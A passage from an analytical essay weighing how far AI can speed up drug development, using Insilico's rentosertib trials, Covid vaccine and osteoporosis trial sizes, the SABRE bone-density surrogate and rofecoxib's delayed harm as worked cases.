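A laboratory manager who commented on the essay estimates that success is 80% preparation, 15% documentation and only 5% carrying out the experiment. If these are shares of working time, a standard formula shows how much automation could help:

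overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster that share gets. Robots that carried out experiments instantly would make the manager's work only about 5% faster overall. Halving the time spent on preparation and documentation would make the work 90% faster. The manager reports getting two to three times as much done after two weeks with an AI agent that drafts protocols and laboratory notes. This is one person's impression, but it fits the calculation.

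Models could also shorten the time spent analysing results. GPT-5 mostly received tidy measurements, whereas laboratory staff often have to interpret failed experiments and unclear images. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks to test how well agents interpret such data.

### Is speed biology's main obstacle?

Several readers disagreed with Malina in comments published by Asimov Press. One argued that good science mainly needs time, patience and thought. Another thought unpredictability was a bigger problem, because a biologist may lose weeks before learning that a different buffer would have worked. A third objected to the suggestion that biologists lack urgency and said they would already work faster if they could.

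The objection about unpredictability partly supports faster testing, because a laboratory that can try ten buffers overnight has less need to guess the right one. But a team still has to decide which problem to work on, however fast its tests are. One reader worried that decades spent improving antibody production in hamster cells had kept researchers from developing a better system. Someone pointed out in reply that the same work had made production far cheaper and more reliable.

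Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for scientific reasoning, similarly argues that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "not throughput-limited" (quoted in Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). He thinks that testing more candidates leads to slightly better drugs, while breakthroughs come from connecting separate areas of knowledge. Lila has a commercial interest in this view. It also says it developed an experimental cancer treatment for about 1% of what the leading effort cost, but it has published this only as a company case study.

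At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots make and test new materials, such as those for batteries, and AI uses each result to plan the next experiment. Sisson reports that the lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. It still needs people when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. In 2023 the lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They later had to correct the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

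## Rentosertib: an AI-designed drug in clinical trials

Ginkgo's robots could measure within a day or two how much protein a recipe made, but finding out whether an AI-designed drug helps patients takes years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company founded in 2014, used AI to design its drug rentosertib and to choose the drug's target, the protein it acts on. The company hopes to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Two existing drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the disease but don't reverse it.

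### Which stages became faster

In February 2021 Insilico announced that it had a molecule ready for the last safety studies before human trials. Kahn (2021), in *Startup says A.I. helped it find treatment for rare lung disease*, reported that this had taken less than 18 months, whereas the process often takes more than four years. The later stages have been much slower:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
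|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | Second half of 2019 to February 2021 | Under 18 months |
| Final safety studies and a tiny test dose in people | February 2021 to February 2022 | 12 months |
| Phase I and preparation for phase II | February 2022 to June 2023 | 16 months |
| Phase IIa | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months |
| Analysis and preparation for phase III | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months |
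| Phase III (planned) | September 2026 to December 2029 | 39 months |
| Application and approval (planned) | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 months |

Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) reports when phase I started. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first phase III patient had taken the drug. Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) describes a company briefing that gave the planned dates.

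AI saved between one and three years, depending on the comparison. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that companies usually need 2.5 to 4 years to reach the same point, but its *Annual Report 2025* gives an average of 4.5 years. If the remaining stages go to plan, the project will take about 11 years instead of 12 to 14. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even instant design would have saved only another 18 months.

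The 25 months between the last phase IIa patient and the first phase III patient were longer than the whole design stage. In 2024 Zhavoronkov told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that a phase IIb trial of about 270 patients could start by the second half of 2025. The company later decided to skip that phase in China and go straight to phase III, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The disease is the reason phase III treatment lasts 52 weeks, but it wasn't the reason for this gap. Regulators, funding and company decisions can all cause such a delay, so Insilico might have saved more time by shortening the gap than by designing the molecule faster.

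### How the software chose a target and a molecule

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early work. The program PandaOmics analysed molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers limited the search to kinases, a family of proteins that drugs can often block, and filtered for novelty. The program ranked the kinase TNIK first.

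To check the ranking method, the researchers trained it on data from before a certain date and tested whether it could predict which targets drug companies would take up later. This is a reasonable test of foresight but a weaker test of medical value, because a program could score well by picking targets that companies took up but that turned out to be useless in patients, as many do.

A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early molecules blocked TNIK strongly but dissolved poorly, and liver preparations broke them down quickly. Further rounds of design improved these properties and produced rentosertib. When Insilico Medicine announced the molecule, it said it had made and tested fewer than 80 molecules and spent about $1.8 million on the IPF work.

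The software benefited from earlier work by other scientists, who had already published TNIK's three-dimensional structure and several molecules that block it, one of which had prevented a fibrosis-related change in lung cancer cells. The $1.8 million also covers only this project, not the years of work on the software. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI drug design, notes that critics made the same objection to an earlier project, whose widely quoted timeline left out the time needed to develop the model. Insilico spent between $78 million and $97 million a year on research and development from 2022 to 2025. In 2025, 58% of that year's spending went to outside contractors for laboratory work, trials and related services.

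Before human trials, researchers injured the lungs of mice with a chemical that causes scarring and tested rentosertib on the animals for two weeks. At the two higher doses, it reduced the scarred area by more than 75% compared with untreated mice. Its effect on breathing was similar to nintedanib's. In phase I, 78 healthy volunteers took part in a trial of single doses or a week of daily doses, and tolerated the drug well.

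### The phase IIa trial

The next trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. According to *AI Meets IPF*, the trial team's summary of its 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, 18 patients took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day and 17 took a placebo, all for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. About half the patients also took nintedanib or pirfenidone.

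The trial's main purpose was to assess safety, and the proportion of patients with side effects was similar in all four groups. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), by PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, reports that the most common side effects were abnormal liver function and diarrhoea. Each affected 14.8% of patients, which matches eight of the 54 people who took rentosertib. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were also the most common reasons for stopping treatment, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Drug Discovery and Development. All the side effects cleared up after patients stopped taking the drug.

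PUMCH says the trial found no serious safety issues. The paper is more cautious, reporting that serious treatment-related side effects were rare and about equally common in each group. Liver problems in a 12-week trial deserve close attention because patients will take the drug for a year in phase III, and perhaps for life after approval.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on placebo (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6 mL). Patients on the highest dose also reported less trouble from coughing, but those on the two lower doses reported no meaningful improvement.

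### How much so small a trial can establish

The important number is the difference between the two groups, which was 118.7 mL. A rough interval for it can be worked out from the published ones:

standard error of a group's average ≈ width of its 95% interval ÷ 3.92

standard error of the difference ≈ √(44.6² + 48.9²) ≈ 66 mL

The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about −11 mL to 248 mL, so the drug may have a large benefit, but the data are also just compatible with no benefit. Insilico also tested three doses and emphasised the one with the best result, which makes a good result by chance more likely. However, lung capacity improved more at higher doses, as one would expect if the drug works.

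One patient could have changed the result a lot. When Insilico first announced the trial's results, it gave the fall in lung capacity on placebo as 62.3 mL, GEN reported, three times the figure it published later. *AI Meets IPF* mentions an extra analysis that excluded one placebo patient and one patient on the lowest dose, because their lung capacity had differed by more than 600 mL between two measurements before treatment. If the placebo patient's capacity then rose by about 650 mL during the trial, excluding that patient would explain the whole gap between the two figures. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but it shows how much one patient can change an average across 17 people.

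The small number of patients also limits the safety findings. If a side effect harms 1 patient in 20, there is a 6% chance that none of 54 patients will have it, and a 40% chance that none of the 18 on the highest dose will. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said larger studies would need to confirm the findings (Insilico Medicine). The trial gave Insilico good reason to run a larger one and helped it choose a dose, but did not establish that rentosertib works.

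Another IPF drug, bexotegrast, shows why the next trial also had to be longer. Its maker, Pliant, began a larger trial after a successful 12-week phase II trial. Clinical Trials Arena reports that at week 12 of the larger trial, patients on the two doses had lost 72 mL and 46 mL less lung capacity than those on placebo. But Pliant stopped the trial in March 2025 because more patients on the drug than on placebo were getting worse, going into hospital with breathing problems or dying. According to Fierce Biotech's *Pliant ends lung disease program after assessing rise in adverse events*, the average time to progression was 33 weeks, so the earlier trial may have ended too soon to detect the harm.

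Lung capacity at 12 weeks was therefore a poor surrogate endpoint for bexotegrast. Rentosertib acts on a different target and may not have the same problem. Its phase III trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, long enough to reveal a similar pattern if there is one.

### How often drugs succeed

The trade association BIO and two data companies studied thousands of drug programmes in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). About 8% of drugs that entered phase I were eventually approved, on average 10.5 years later. On its current schedule, rentosertib would take about eight and a half years from entering phase I to approval.

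Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first count for AI-discovered drugs in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but they suggest where AI helped first:

| Stage | Success rate for all drugs, 2011–2020 | AI-discovered drugs in the 2024 count |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase II | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
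| Phase III | 58% | Too few to count |
| Regulator's review | 91% | Too few to count |

The encouraging phase I result suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates. Chemistry42 had to do this after its first molecules broke down too quickly. Most drugs fail in phase II, often because the target matters less in patients than it did in animals. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, so they are too few to show whether AI chooses better targets.

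pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO* lists later successes in a phase III trial of zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that it describes as AI-designed, and in early trials of Recursion's REC-4881 for an inherited bowel disease. These examples don't establish a success rate, and Recursion dropped another drug, REC-994, in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Insilico's numbers give some idea of how slowly results arrive. By July 2026 it had selected 31 molecules for development, and regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials, but only rentosertib had reached phase III.

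No AI-designed drug had won approval by the end of 2025. Zasocitinib had come closest, but an approved psoriasis drug already acted on the same target, TYK2. Its success is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but very little evidence that they can find a new target. Rentosertib is a harder test because its target is new to IPF. Drugs that enter phase III have about a 52% chance of approval on average, but rentosertib's chance is probably lower because it skipped phase IIb and several other IPF drugs have failed in late trials.

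### What an approved drug costs

Estimates of the cost of a new drug range from under $200 million to $2.6 billion, partly because they count different things. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US, 2000-2018* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a successful drug costs an average of about $173 million in direct spending. Adding the cost of drugs that fail raises this to $516 million. Adding the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, raises it to $879 million.

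DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimated a much higher cost of $1.4 billion including failures, or $2.6 billion with the cost of capital added. Their data came from ten companies and is confidential, so outsiders cannot check it. Sertkaya and colleagues used public and commercial data from across the industry. Differences in the drugs and companies studied probably explain much of the remaining gap.

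Because of the cost of capital, a dollar spent early adds more to a drug's total cost than a dollar spent late. At the 10.5% annual rate that DiMasi and colleagues used, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. Work before human trials makes up about 43% of their $2.6 billion total. Faster and cheaper design could therefore reduce a drug's cost by a larger proportion than it reduces development time.

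A higher success rate would reduce the cost of failures and the number of patients in trials of ineffective drugs. About 13 drugs now enter phase I for each one approved. If phase II success rose from 29% to 40% and nothing else changed, that number would fall to about nine.

### Does faster design help if the tests are poor?

A simplified version of Scannell and Bosley's model shows why a slightly better test can be worth more than a great many extra compounds. Suppose that test scores and real benefits both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between them, and that a team develops the compound with the highest of N scores. On average:

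real benefit of the chosen compound = r × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average highest score among N compounds, and both benefit and score are in standard deviations above the mean. m(N) grows very slowly with N, from about 3.24 for a thousand compounds to 3.85 for ten thousand.

| Correlation between test and real benefit | Best of 1,000 compounds | Best of 10,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
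| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as testing ten times as many compounds. The effect is greater for a weaker test, where raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as testing about 75 times as many.

The tests that IPF drugs go through before human trials seem to be poor. Ren and colleagues write that earlier targets failed to produce effective treatments in patients. The mice in their main experiment had a chemical injury that was three weeks old, while most people with IPF are over 60 and their lungs deteriorate over years. If AI produces ten times as many molecules and researchers test them all in the same kind of mice, they will mostly find molecules that work better in mice.

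Faster design could still help by sending more candidates into human trials, which are a much better test. But patients, hospitals and money are limited, so many of the extra candidates would have to wait, just as thousands of extra AI research agents would if they shared the same chips. When Insilico announced the molecule, BioCentury's *Insilico’s IPF candidate links, and tests, AI-led target and compound discovery* (2021) identified the central question as whether this way of working would improve the chances of success in the clinic, as well as the speed and cost of getting there.

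Optimists reply that AI can improve the tests too. PandaOmics began with tissue from patients, and data from people should predict human results better than data from mice. There is good evidence that human data can help. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that drugs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics links their target to the disease. Software that finds more such links could improve success rates substantially.

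Trials can also supply data for better models. In the phase IIa trial, researchers measured proteins in patients' blood and found that COL1A1, a marker of scarring, fell most in those on the highest dose. Patients whose COL1A1 fell further tended to gain more lung capacity. If a blood test after a few weeks could predict how patients would be a year later, companies could drop bad drugs much sooner. But the researchers compared the protein with lung capacity at 12 weeks, the same measure that looked good for bexotegrast. The phase III trial will also collect protein data, and its longer follow-up will better test whether early protein changes predict later outcomes.

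As optimists argue, the largest gains will probably come from better predictions rather than faster chemistry. Developers of prediction models can learn from decades of past trials, including the failures, but they must wait years to learn whether their newest predictions were right. It would take about 140 phase II results to reliably distinguish a 40% success rate from the usual 29%. Rentosertib's phase III trial will add one result to the evidence at the end of 2029 if recruitment goes to plan.

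## Covid-19 vaccines and osteoporosis drugs: what sets the length of a trial

Rentosertib's phase III trial should take a little over three years. In 2020 Moderna, an American biotechnology company, took a Covid-19 vaccine from design through its main trial to authorisation in 11 months. Companies that test osteoporosis drugs often spend three to five years on phase III alone, even though these drugs usually succeed. Most of the difference comes from how often the outcome being counted occurs and how strongly the treatment changes it.

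### Eleven months from sequence to authorisation

Moderna's vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike on the virus's surface. The company's scientists needed only the virus's genetic sequence to design it, not the virus itself. Gigafact, a fact-checking network, lists the dates up to the first injection.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the sequence |
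|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna finalises the design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| 16 March | The first phase I volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | Phase III begins | 198 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first phase III result | 310 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use | 342 |

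The design took less than 1% of the total time, partly because much of the science was already done. According to *COVID-19 vaccines*, a review of the vaccines' development, Moderna could draw on earlier research into the related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The company had also agreed to treat the new virus as a drill to test how quickly it and the US National Institutes of Health could respond to an outbreak, according to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*.

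The phases of Moderna's vaccine trials overlapped. The FDA cleared phase II on 12 May, six days before Moderna announced its first phase I results, according to Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna timeline*. Flagship is the investment firm that founded Moderna. Phase III was still running when regulators authorised the vaccine.

Moderna also prepared for mass production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. In April the US government promised up to $483 million to speed up development, and in May Moderna made a deal with the manufacturer Lonza, aiming to make up to a billion doses a year. Much of this spending would have been wasted if the vaccine had failed.

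The FDA authorised the vaccine 32 days after the first phase III result. The agency usually takes about six months to decide on a new drug after the final submission, although an emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval. The quick authorisation also meant that researchers could not compare the vaccine and placebo groups over several years because, as *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out, volunteers in the placebo group would now get the vaccine too.

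Finally, the virus was spreading fast, so volunteers in the placebo group soon began to fall ill. The United States passed 20 million infections by the end of 2020, according to AJMC's *A Timeline of COVID-19 Developments in 2020* (2021).

### Drugs that usually work but take years to test

Osteoporosis weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. About a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for new osteoporosis drugs. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like the loss women have after menopause, and a drug's effect in these rats is a good predictor of its effect in patients.

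In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, who holds a doctorate in genomics and campaigns for faster trials, uses osteoporosis to show that effective drugs can still need long, expensive trials. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

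A higher success rate would not shorten phase III trials, and it would only modestly reduce what companies spend on them for each success. At $500 million a trial and a success rate of 83.7%, that spending is about $597 million. If every drug succeeded, it would fall to $500 million.

Trial costs are probably not the only reason companies stay away, because even after a cheap trial a company would still have the problem of selling the drug. *Proxy Praxis*, Teslo's earlier case study for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive drug treatment. Romosozumab, the newest drug, was approved in 2019 but attracted few patients because of its price, its injections and its warnings about heart risks.

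### Counting infections and fractures

In both kinds of trial, researchers compare how many people in each group have an event, such as an infection or a fracture. The number they can expect is:

expected events = participants × yearly event rate × years

*Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports that Moderna's phase III trial had 30,420 participants, with 185 cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Half the participants were in each group, and the typical follow-up was about two months. This implies that about 7.3% of the placebo group would have fallen ill in a year:

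15,210 × 0.073 × 1/6 ≈ 185

The vaccine therefore prevented about 94% of cases (1 − 11/185), with a 95% confidence interval of 89.3% to 96.8%, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. If the virus had spread at a tenth of that rate, the trial would have needed 20 months to record as many cases among the same volunteers.

Suppose the same volunteers had instead tested an osteoporosis drug that prevents 30% of fractures, and that 1% of untreated people break a bone each year. After two months, there would be about 25 fractures in the placebo group and 18 in the treated group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

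The number of events researchers need depends on how well the treatment works. For two equal groups and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual statistical threshold, a common approximation is:

events needed ≈ 42 ÷ (ln(1 − reduction))²

Here ln is the natural logarithm and the reduction is the share of events that the treatment prevents. The table again assumes that 1% of untreated people have a fracture each year.

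| Share of fractures prevented | Fractures needed, both groups together | Participants in a three-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 31,200 |
| 30% | 330 | 12,900 |
| 50% | 87 | 3,900 |
| 70% | 29 | 1,500 |
| All | about 10 | 700 |

The approximation doesn't work for a perfect drug, so the last row uses a direct probability calculation. The trial in the 30% row is close in size and length to real osteoporosis trials.

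A drug that prevented every fracture would make the trial much smaller, but the trial would still need more people if fractures were rarer. A one-year trial would need about 2,000 people if 1% of untreated people had a fracture each year, and about 20,000 if 0.1% did.

Effective older drugs make new ones harder to test. If researchers compare a new drug with one that already halves the fracture rate, they need twice as many participants to detect a further 30% reduction as they would to detect a 30% reduction against a placebo. Mary Bouxsein, a professor of orthopaedic surgery at Harvard, warned in 2008 that the need for larger trials was making osteoporosis research too expensive.

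### Could better drugs cut trials to a year?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on the need to evaluate "drugs that barely work or ambiguously work". A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to decide whether it is worth taking. Amodei expects powerful AI to produce much better drugs and suggests that each could take about a year from start to finish.

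Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if everyone is confident in a drug, researchers must still recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship the doses and wait for results. Teslo attributes the one-year figure to Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, Patel supposes a year, while Amodei says only that trials will go much faster, "but not infinitely fast". The criticism still applies because Amodei had already given the figure in the essay.

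Teslo is right that confidence alone doesn't shorten a trial, as osteoporosis shows. But Amodei's argument is mainly about the size of a drug's effect. A drug can be almost certain to work and still prevent only 30% of fractures. If AI designed one that prevented 70%, a three-year trial would need 1,500 participants instead of 12,900, and a one-year trial would need about 4,500.

A higher chance of success can also save time indirectly, by making it sensible to pay for later steps in advance, as Moderna and the US government did:

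spending wasted per success = advance spending × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the chance that the product succeeds. If p is 10%, a company that spends $100 million on early manufacturing for every candidate wastes, on average, $900 million on failures for each success. If p is 80%, it wastes $25 million. So if AI greatly improved the odds, companies could overlap phases much more often without a government to cover the risk.

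Large effects can shorten a trial, because a committee looks at the results partway through and can recommend stopping if the benefit is overwhelming. The committee must apply a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, because ten checks at that level would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. Moderna's first announced result came from such an interim analysis of 95 cases. Teslo accepts that early stopping happens but doubts that it is a general solution.

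That doubt is justified for slow diseases. Enrolling more participants can shorten a trial only if the events it measures start to occur soon. If a drug given at 50 is meant to prevent dementia at 75, almost nobody in either group will develop dementia in the first year, so enrolling more people would hardly help. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing and hopes for better laboratory models and early measures of ageing.

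Testing for safety also takes time. Merck spent 12 years on odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug, and enrolled more than 16,000 women. The drug prevented fractures, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis found a higher risk of stroke. If a drug causes one extra stroke for every 200 women who take it, a trial of 16,000 with half on the drug would have about 40 extra strokes. A trial of 1,000 would have two or three, too few to distinguish from chance.

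Amodei uses the Covid-19 vaccine as an example of what a very effective product makes possible. He says that approval took nine months, which matches the time from the first injection, and that it arguably should have taken about two. But according to *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of mRNA vaccines, volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and cases counted only from 14 days after the second. A two-month trial would therefore have left less than three weeks for counting cases. If all the volunteers had joined on the first day, about 55 people in the placebo group would have fallen ill in those weeks at the trial's average rate. That is enough to prove that the vaccine worked, but the trial would have had to start without phase I or II and end with very little evidence on safety.

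A one-year trial is therefore plausible for a drug with a large effect on a common outcome that appears quickly. For osteoporosis, it would require an exceptionally good drug and a willingness to accept less safety evidence. For diseases that take decades to develop, researchers would have to measure a different outcome. Amodei's later position, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is closer to Teslo's. He warns that AI will overload the drug-approval system unless regulators reform it, and he calls for better surrogate endpoints, which Teslo also wants, as Transformer, a publication about AI, points out.

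### Twelve years to qualify a measure of bone density

The obvious surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis is bone mineral density, which doctors measure with a low-dose X-ray scan. A density trial needs far fewer participants than a fracture trial because every participant provides a useful measurement, whereas most participants in a fracture trial never break a bone.

Until the 1990s, companies tested osteoporosis drugs by measuring bone density. They had to count fractures after a trial showed that fluoride raised density without preventing them. Fluoride changes the chemistry of bone, making it denser but more brittle.

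In 2013 Bouxsein and other academics founded SABRE, a project to find out whether bone density was a reliable measure for modern drugs. Doctors had measured it in almost every osteoporosis trial, so SABRE needed no new patients. But the data were scattered among companies, and some had changed hands in mergers, so the team had to trace each set and negotiate for it, which took until 2018. SABRE had about $2 million for more than a decade of work, or 0.4% of the cost of one $500 million trial.

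Funding is low because each company has a reason to leave the cost to others. Once the FDA has qualified a surrogate, any company can use it, including those that paid nothing towards the research.

SABRE eventually combined data on more than 160,000 patients from 52 randomised trials, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. The researchers compared how much each drug raised bone density with how much it reduced fractures. For spinal fractures and for non-spinal fractures as a group, at least one density measure had an R² above 0.65, meaning it explained more than 65% of the variation in results between trials. The evidence for hip fractures alone was weaker because they are rarer.

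The FDA's review then took seven years from SABRE's first submission in 2018. In March 2024 the agency said it would decide by January 2025, but it missed that date by 11 months. In July 2025 it allowed one company, Entera Bio, to use bone density in a phase III trial without waiting for the decision. Entera was developing a bone-building pill and could not have afforded a fracture trial.

On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a measure that companies can use instead of fractures in phase III trials. It applies to trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. *Proxy Praxis* estimates that such trials will need 500 to 1,000 patients, cost less than $100 million and take less than 18 months. The estimate of their length looks too low, because the change in bone density is measured after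 24 months.

Little of this 12-year delay came from biology. Bone density measurement had been routine since the 1980s, and the trials were complete. More staff, a shared archive of trial data and a prompt decision could have saved years. Validating a new marker would take longer, because researchers would first have to run trials linking it to patients' health.

### When the surrogate is wrong

If a surrogate misleads regulators, patients may take a useless or harmful drug and miss a better treatment. Lung capacity after 12 weeks was a misleading surrogate for bexotegrast, the lung drug whose harm appeared only in a longer trial. Because fluoride failed, companies could not rely on bone density again for about 30 years.

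SABRE's evidence makes a failure like fluoride's unlikely for drugs that work like those in its data. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (2025), one of the project's papers, extends the result to drugs that act in different ways and to trials of different designs. A drug with an entirely new mechanism could still raise bone density without preventing fractures. *Proxy Praxis* argues that modern animal tests of bone strength would catch a drug like fluoride before it reached patients, which is reasonable but not certain.

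A drug can also improve a valid surrogate while causing harm elsewhere in the body. Bone density could have correctly predicted that odanacatib would prevent fractures, but it could not have revealed the strokes. A company that replaces a trial of 16,000 women with one of 1,000 loses most of its chance to discover such a side effect before approval. The FDA could reduce this risk by requiring companies to follow many patients after the drug goes on sale.

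### Shorter trials attract more research

The length of trials affects which diseases companies work on. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and companies often file before trials begin, so each extra year of testing leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) used records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 to test whether this discourages research.

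A company-funded trial in patients whose prostate cancer had spread took three years. A trial funded by the US National Cancer Institute in patients with early prostate cancer took 18 years because these patients live much longer. The records contained nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, about 6,000 for cancers that hadn't, and only about 500 aimed at prevention.

This pattern alone doesn't show that delay is the cause, because early cancers could be harder to study or less profitable. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where researchers can use blood counts and similar surrogate measures instead of waiting for deaths. Surrogates supported 92% of approvals for these blood cancers, against 53% for other cancers. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates, or 59% to 78% more after two different adjustments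 for market size.

Teslo describes the 112% as extra private investment, but the figure includes trials with any funder. Other results in the paper support the point about companies. Longer survival reduced the number of both publicly and privately funded trials, but the reduction was about 50% larger for privately funded ones. All six approved drugs for preventing cancer had relied on surrogate endpoints or public money.

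The comparison between cancers is good evidence that delay matters, even though blood cancers could differ from others in many ways, because the two groups had similar numbers of trials when patients survived only a short time and surrogates saved little. Budish and colleagues estimate that each year saved raises research investment by 7% to 23%. If the same holds for osteoporosis, cutting two years from its trials would raise investment by roughly 15% to 50%. That would be a helpful but modest change in a field with two late-stage candidates, and the lower cost of density trials may matter more.

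### Faster first trials in people

Surrogate endpoints mainly shorten large, late trials. Teslo also wants more small, early trials, because researchers can use them to learn how a drug behaves in the human body. The results could help train AI models, which are now trained mostly on data from cells and animals.

In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee of doctors and scientists has approved them. The researchers notify the national regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial but doesn't repeat the committee's review. In the United States, researchers usually need approval from an ethics board and clearance from the FDA. Teslo proposes that the United States adopt the Australian system for most first trials of conventional drugs, while the FDA continues to review riskier products such as new gene therapies.

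Teslo says that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast, but bases this on informal interviews with industry leaders. The FDA's review takes only 30 days, so any saving much longer than that must come mostly from simpler preparation. Saving a few months would make little difference to a drug that needs ten years of development, but it would matter more to a team that wants to test a molecule in a few people, improve it and test it again.

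The FDA has also begun to consider changes to early trials. Delaney (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, describes two requests for information from spring 2026, one on using AI to improve decisions in early trials and the other on finding new uses for drugs already on the market. The first concerns a planned pilot programme, according to the Milken Institute's *Request for Information on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*. A request for information doesn't change any rules, so neither has shortened a trial yet.

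Amodei would go further and have regulators set standards now for accepting AI predictions in place of some tests, including certain animal studies and part of a trial's comparison group. Setting them early makes sense because regulators could then accept a method as soon as it proved reliable. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) supports using AI to produce better evidence but warns that a prediction is not itself evidence that a drug helps patients. To show that a prediction can replace a test, researchers would have to compare it with results from many completed trials, as SABRE did for bone density, and companies would have to share the data.

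## Rofecoxib: a harm recognised years after approval

In May 1999 the FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, mainly to people with arthritis. Merck had tested it on more than 5,000 patients against a placebo and older painkillers, and the FDA had reviewed the results. AI developers rarely have evidence this strong before release. Yet rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, and more than 80 million people had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

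### What a trial can rule out

Suppose a side effect harms a proportion p of patients. The chance that none of n patients in a trial has it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three. If a trial of n patients finds no cases of a side effect,

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 1 in 1,000. About 20 million Americans took rofecoxib, according to *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a US Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004. A side effect at that rate would have harmed about 20,000 of them.

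The rule doesn't work for heart attacks, because some patients have them even without the drug. Researchers have to compare two groups, and they need about 87 heart attacks to detect a doubling of the risk reliably, according to the formula for osteoporosis trials. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), Jüni, Nartey and colleagues counted only 12 in the arthritis trials that Merck submitted before approval.

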